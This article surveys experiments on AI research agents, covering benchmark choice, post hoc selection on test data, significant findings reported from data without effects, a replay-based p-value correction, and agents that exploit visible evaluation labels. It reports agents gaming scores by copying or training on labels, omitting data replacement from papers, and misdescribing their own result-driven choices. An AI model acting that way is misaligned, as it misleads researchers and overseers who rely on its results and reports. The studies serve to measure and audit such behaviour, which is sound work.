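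One experiment tested how the systems choose benchmarks. The team built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, and asked each system to pick four. When The AI Scientist v2 was given only the names, 18.0 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups. When it was also given the best known score on each dataset, which was higher for easier data, the share rose to 47.1 per cent. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in about 80 per cent of the runs in which it chose any, with or without the scores.

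The system favoured easy data before it had run any experiments, so this preference is not post hoc selection. It may not help a system claim a record, since a high best-known score leaves less room for improvement. But it limits the research to data on which methods already work, and Gencoglu and colleagues feared that human researchers do the same.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels without telling the systems. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80 or 70 per cent, and a higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 per cent in 4 of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a subsample or with data it generated itself, but had not looked at the test labels. The finished papers sometimes did not mention the replacement.

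The most direct test of post hoc selection concerned the step at which a system decides which of its experiments to develop or report. From each of 20 projects, the team took five candidate studies whose training, validation and test scores all put them in the same order. It then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. Each system chose from the original and the altered sets 200 times each. The table shows how often it picked each candidate, in per cent:

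| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

Reversing the test scores would have made no difference if the systems had ignored them, so both systems used the test set as a validation set, at least partly. However, the reversed sets are artificial, and a careful person might also distrust a model that did well in validation but terribly on the test.

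The experiment also does not measure how much this habit inflates scores. The test set had 10,000 examples. If five candidates all had a true accuracy of 80 per cent and made unrelated mistakes, picking the one with the highest test score would inflate the reported accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems chose metrics because they gave better results. They offered the systems two equally reasonable metrics and added label noise that lowered the score on one or the other. When the metric that gives more weight to examples with many shapes came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less favourable.

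### Auditing the paper and auditing the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, could detect such problems. It looked for four flaws: unsuitable benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics and post hoc selection. For each flaw, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It was right 51.4 per cent of the time when given only the finished paper, which is close to chance, and 74.0 per cent when also given the logs and code. For post hoc selection alone, its accuracy rose from 53.5 to 70.0 per cent.

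A stronger model might make better use of the logs, but no auditor can find discarded experiments in a paper that leaves them out. The 74 per cent figure is a less certain guide to real audits. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team planted them by hand, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The auditor also raised a false alarm on 30 per cent of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given flaw, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's alarms would be correct.

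Auditors also need access to the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found released code for 83 per cent of them, but released random seeds or logs, which are needed to reproduce a run, for only 38 per cent.

### Significant findings in data without effects

Luo and colleagues' systems ran on language models available in 2025. Gunsilius and colleagues tested four much newer agents on statistical analysis. They simulated 100 datasets from a randomised trial of an invented employment programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. Nothing in the simulation depended on the programme, so every true effect was zero.

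The instructions asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let the agent choose the outcome, the follow-up time, the group of participants and the control variables. A test fixed in advance would be significant 5 per cent of the time. The agents led with a significant result far more often:

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant finding (%) | Share of those whose opening gave no reason for doubt (%) | Significant and no reason for doubt (% of all reports) |
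|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98 | 85 | 83 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 | 70 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 | 31 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 | 35 | 19 |

The rates in the first column are high because the agents chose their analyses and tested them on the same data. Nine outcomes at two times give 18 possible tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60 per cent of datasets, and the agents also tried subgroups and different control variables. In reports that led with a significant finding, the median number of tests that an agent said it had run ranged from 90 for Luna to 378 for Opus. The chosen analyses were sound in themselves. When the team ran the agents' saved programs on new data without effects, only 4 to 6 per cent of the results were significant.

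The instructions invited this search and also told the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was. The last column is therefore a better measure of how often a hurried reader would be misled. Calling a finding exploratory did not count as a reason for doubt. By this measure, the two Claude agents did much better than the two GPT agents, but still far worse than a test fixed in advance. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected for multiple tests somewhere in nearly all their reports of significant findings, but put the corrected figure in the opening of at most a quarter of them.

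### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

The p-value of a result is the probability of getting one at least as strong if there were no effect. It is wrong when an agent picks the analysis because the result looks strong. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate how wrong by running the agent again on other versions of the data:

1. Let the agent analyse the full data, and save the program for its chosen analysis. Call its p-value $u$.
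2. Draw many small random subsamples of the data, and run the saved program on each.
3. Sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at most $u$ and those where it is larger.
4. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions.
5. Count how often the agent picks the same analysis. Call the rate $a_1$ in the favourable group and $a_0$ in the other.

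The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

If there is no effect, a p-value of at most $u$ occurs with probability $u$. The numerator is then the probability that the p-value is at most $u$ and the agent picks the analysis, and the denominator is the probability that the agent picks the analysis. Their ratio is the probability of a p-value this small among the cases in which the agent would report one. If the agent's choice does not depend on the result, $a_1=a_0$ and the p-value stays the same.

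Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants before and after a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. They asked the models for the "most statistically compelling finding". Luna reported that employment had risen, with a p-value of 0.025. In the replays, it picked the same analysis in 12.6 per cent of the favourable subsamples and 7.2 per cent of the others, which raises the p-value to 0.043. Sonnet 5.5 usually declined to lead with the most compelling result. It picked its analysis about 90 per cent of the time in both groups of subsamples, so its p-value needed no correction. However, the same model had led with a significant finding in 74 per cent of the datasets without effects, so a model that shows restraint on one task may not do so on another.

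The correction was much larger in the simulated trials, where it multiplied the p-value by a median of 19. Luna repeated its original choice in 10.1 per cent of the favourable subsamples and only 0.3 per cent of the others. The correction reduced the number of datasets with a significant result from 97 of 99 to 5. A valid test should give about five, though with so few datasets the true rate could be about 2 to 11 per cent. On real data from three published studies, with treatments that could have had no effect, the corrected rate was 5.9 per cent.

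The correction makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 79 per cent of datasets, and the corrected test detected it in 50 per cent. The correction also requires many replays, and the main simulation used 640 for each analysis. A team could avoid both the bias and the replays by writing the whole analysis into the agent's instructions, or by letting the agent explore one part of the data and test its finding on the rest. Gunsilius and colleagues object that these options restrict the agent's freedom to explore.

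The method rests on several assumptions:

- The researcher must write the instructions without looking at the data, and must not revise them after seeing results.
- The p-value would have been valid if the researcher had fixed the analysis in advance.
- The agent must describe its analysis accurately and recognise when two analyses are the same.
- The agent must pick the same analysis often enough for the replays to measure the rates. In 19 of the 99 simulated cases, no replay repeated the original choice, and the team counted the result as not significant.
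- Favourable results must influence the agent's choice about as much in a subsample as in the full data.

The last of these is the hardest to check. The replays in the simulation used 200 participants instead of 2,000. A pattern that draws an agent's attention in the full data may not show up in a tenth of it, and running more replays would not fix this.

Asking the agent to correct for the number of tests it ran takes less compute than the replays but is unreliable. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replays gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A valid correction of this kind would also have to count the analyses Sol would have tried if the data had looked different.

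Replays can also show that an agent's account of its own choices is wrong. In another application, Luna analysed surveys on immigration and support for the welfare state. It tried six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Luna's log shows that it made this choice after the results were in, which is evidence of HARKing that auditors of human papers lack. But Luna had also written that trying the other outcomes was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In the replays, it repeated its choice in 15.8 per cent of the favourable subsamples and 6.4 per cent of the others, so the results influenced what it reported.

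The correction applies only to significance tests. It does not estimate how much selection has inflated a network's accuracy, and it can't show whether a finding holds for a different population.

### Searching against a validation score

Bertran and colleagues studied AI agents that improve neural networks, and found almost no overfitting. A Claude agent wrote training code, received a score on a hidden validation set and revised the code, repeating this for up to several hundred rounds. The eight tasks included census data, ImageNet and language modelling. The instructions were neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." The team also scored each new best model on a separate holdout set that the agent never saw. On all eight tasks, the validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout the search.

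A second agent summarised each winning method in at most 32 tokens, to test whether the methods were simple enough to describe briefly. A third agent received only the summary and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model. It succeeded for 38 of 41 improvements. Without a summary, it only reached about the level of the first agent's earliest model, so the summaries did contain useful information. For one language model, a 16-token summary was enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, where the summary no longer had room for the batch size and other settings.

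The search also worked when the first agent was told only whether each model had beaten the best so far, a one-bit version of the Ladder. The models it found did at least as well on the holdout data as those found with full scores. On the five classification tasks, the final validation and holdout accuracies differed by at most 1.9 percentage points.

The holdout scores are better evidence against overfitting than the summaries. The team counted a reproduction as successful if its score was within 5 per cent of the original, which allows a loss of 4.7 points at an accuracy of 94 per cent. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, tuning on the test set inflated CIFAR-10 scores by only 0.12 points, so a model could pass the reproduction test despite a typical amount of overfitting. Contamination is also possible, because Claude may have seen some of these public datasets in its own training.

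### Training on the validation examples

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They let the agents read the validation examples and labels, and told them that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise the validation score. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents then trained on the validation data. At 38 of the 102 points where a model set a new best validation score, that score was more than 10 per cent better than the holdout score.

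Agents working from summaries of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of these 38 results. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so a failed reproduction was a fairly reliable warning. But the design nearly guaranteed the 38 failures, because the agents had no validation data and were told to ignore any part of the summary that mentioned using it. They therefore could not reproduce a score that came from training on that data. The experiment shows that the check catches this kind of cheating, which is useful when nobody has a spare holdout set, but not that it would catch a score inflated by one or two points.

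This stress test changed both the instructions and the access to data. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on each in *Chasing the Public Score*. They placed the labels of a public evaluation set in the agent's files, and a simulated user repeatedly reported the public score and asked for a better one. In a pilot with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all ten runs reached a public score of 100 per cent, while accuracy on hidden examples stayed near 81 per cent. In the main experiment, 403 of 1,326 runs used the public labels to raise the score, usually by copying them into the predictions or training on them. Stronger models used the labels this way more often.

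Visible labels and repeated requests for a higher score can therefore be enough to make an agent exploit the labels, even without an order to win by any means. More insistent users brought the first exploit forward from round 20 to round 4 on average. In a follow-up experiment, an explicit instruction not to exploit the labels reduced the share of exploitative runs from 100 to 8.3 per cent. Hiding the labels is safer than such an instruction, because an agent that sees only scores can't train on the examples used to compute them.

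### When searching does harm

Gunsilius and colleagues' agents produced false findings from almost any data, while Bertran and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of rounds of search without overfitting. The two results are compatible because the same amount of luck affects a p-value and an accuracy score very differently.

If an agent tries 100 independent analyses of an effect that does not exist, the strongest positive estimate will typically be about 2.5 standard errors too high, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The score of the best of 100 equally good models is typically too high by the same number of standard errors, but for classifiers with a true accuracy of 75 per cent and 20,000 test examples, that is only 0.8 percentage points. On Bertran and colleagues' gene data, which had a validation set of this size, accuracy rose from about 57 per cent for an early model to about 75 per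 cent for a final one, so an error of 0.8 points could hardly have changed which methods won.

The agents that improved networks also had real gains to find. In simulations, Gunsilius and colleagues varied the effects and kept the instructions the same. When there were no true effects, every significant finding was false. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 points, which also affected three related outcomes, Luna picked an outcome with no true effect in only 12 of 99 datasets. With an increase of 9.6 points, it did so in one dataset. An agent that looks for the strongest result will usually find a real effect if the effect is large compared with the noise.

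A small validation set makes the noise larger. In the stress test, Bertran and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 pictures to 200. At an accuracy of 90 per cent, the best of 100 equally good models would then score about 5 points too high instead of 1. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from 32 of them. It had results from only six models to work with. Over 34 attempts, its average error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while its error on a seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is a thin test, but an error of 0.01 points is clearly too good to be true. (The agent could use the six models' results directly, so access to the data may have contributed as well.)

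It also matters whether the agents can choose what is measured. Bertran and colleagues set one metric and one validation set for each task, which the agents could not change. In the simulated trials, each agent chose its own outcome and group of participants, so it could search for a combination that happened to produce a striking result.

Agents in Kaggle-style competitions often fall between these cases, because they measure their own progress. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), earlier experiments showed that agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they could choose their final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to repeated use of the validation set, lucky data splits, and agents that manipulate the scores they report. These causes cannot explain the whole gap, however, because choosing and scoring a submission on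 the same test data inflates its result, as it did for Fregonara and colleagues' networks.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) measured the same gap and tried to reduce it, for instance with strict validation rules, but its experiments were too small for strong conclusions. It suggests that the gap grows with the number of different validation procedures among an agent's candidates rather than with the number of candidates. If one candidate's validation procedure is too lenient, that candidate will score higher than the others even though its model is no better, and an agent that trusts the scores will submit it.
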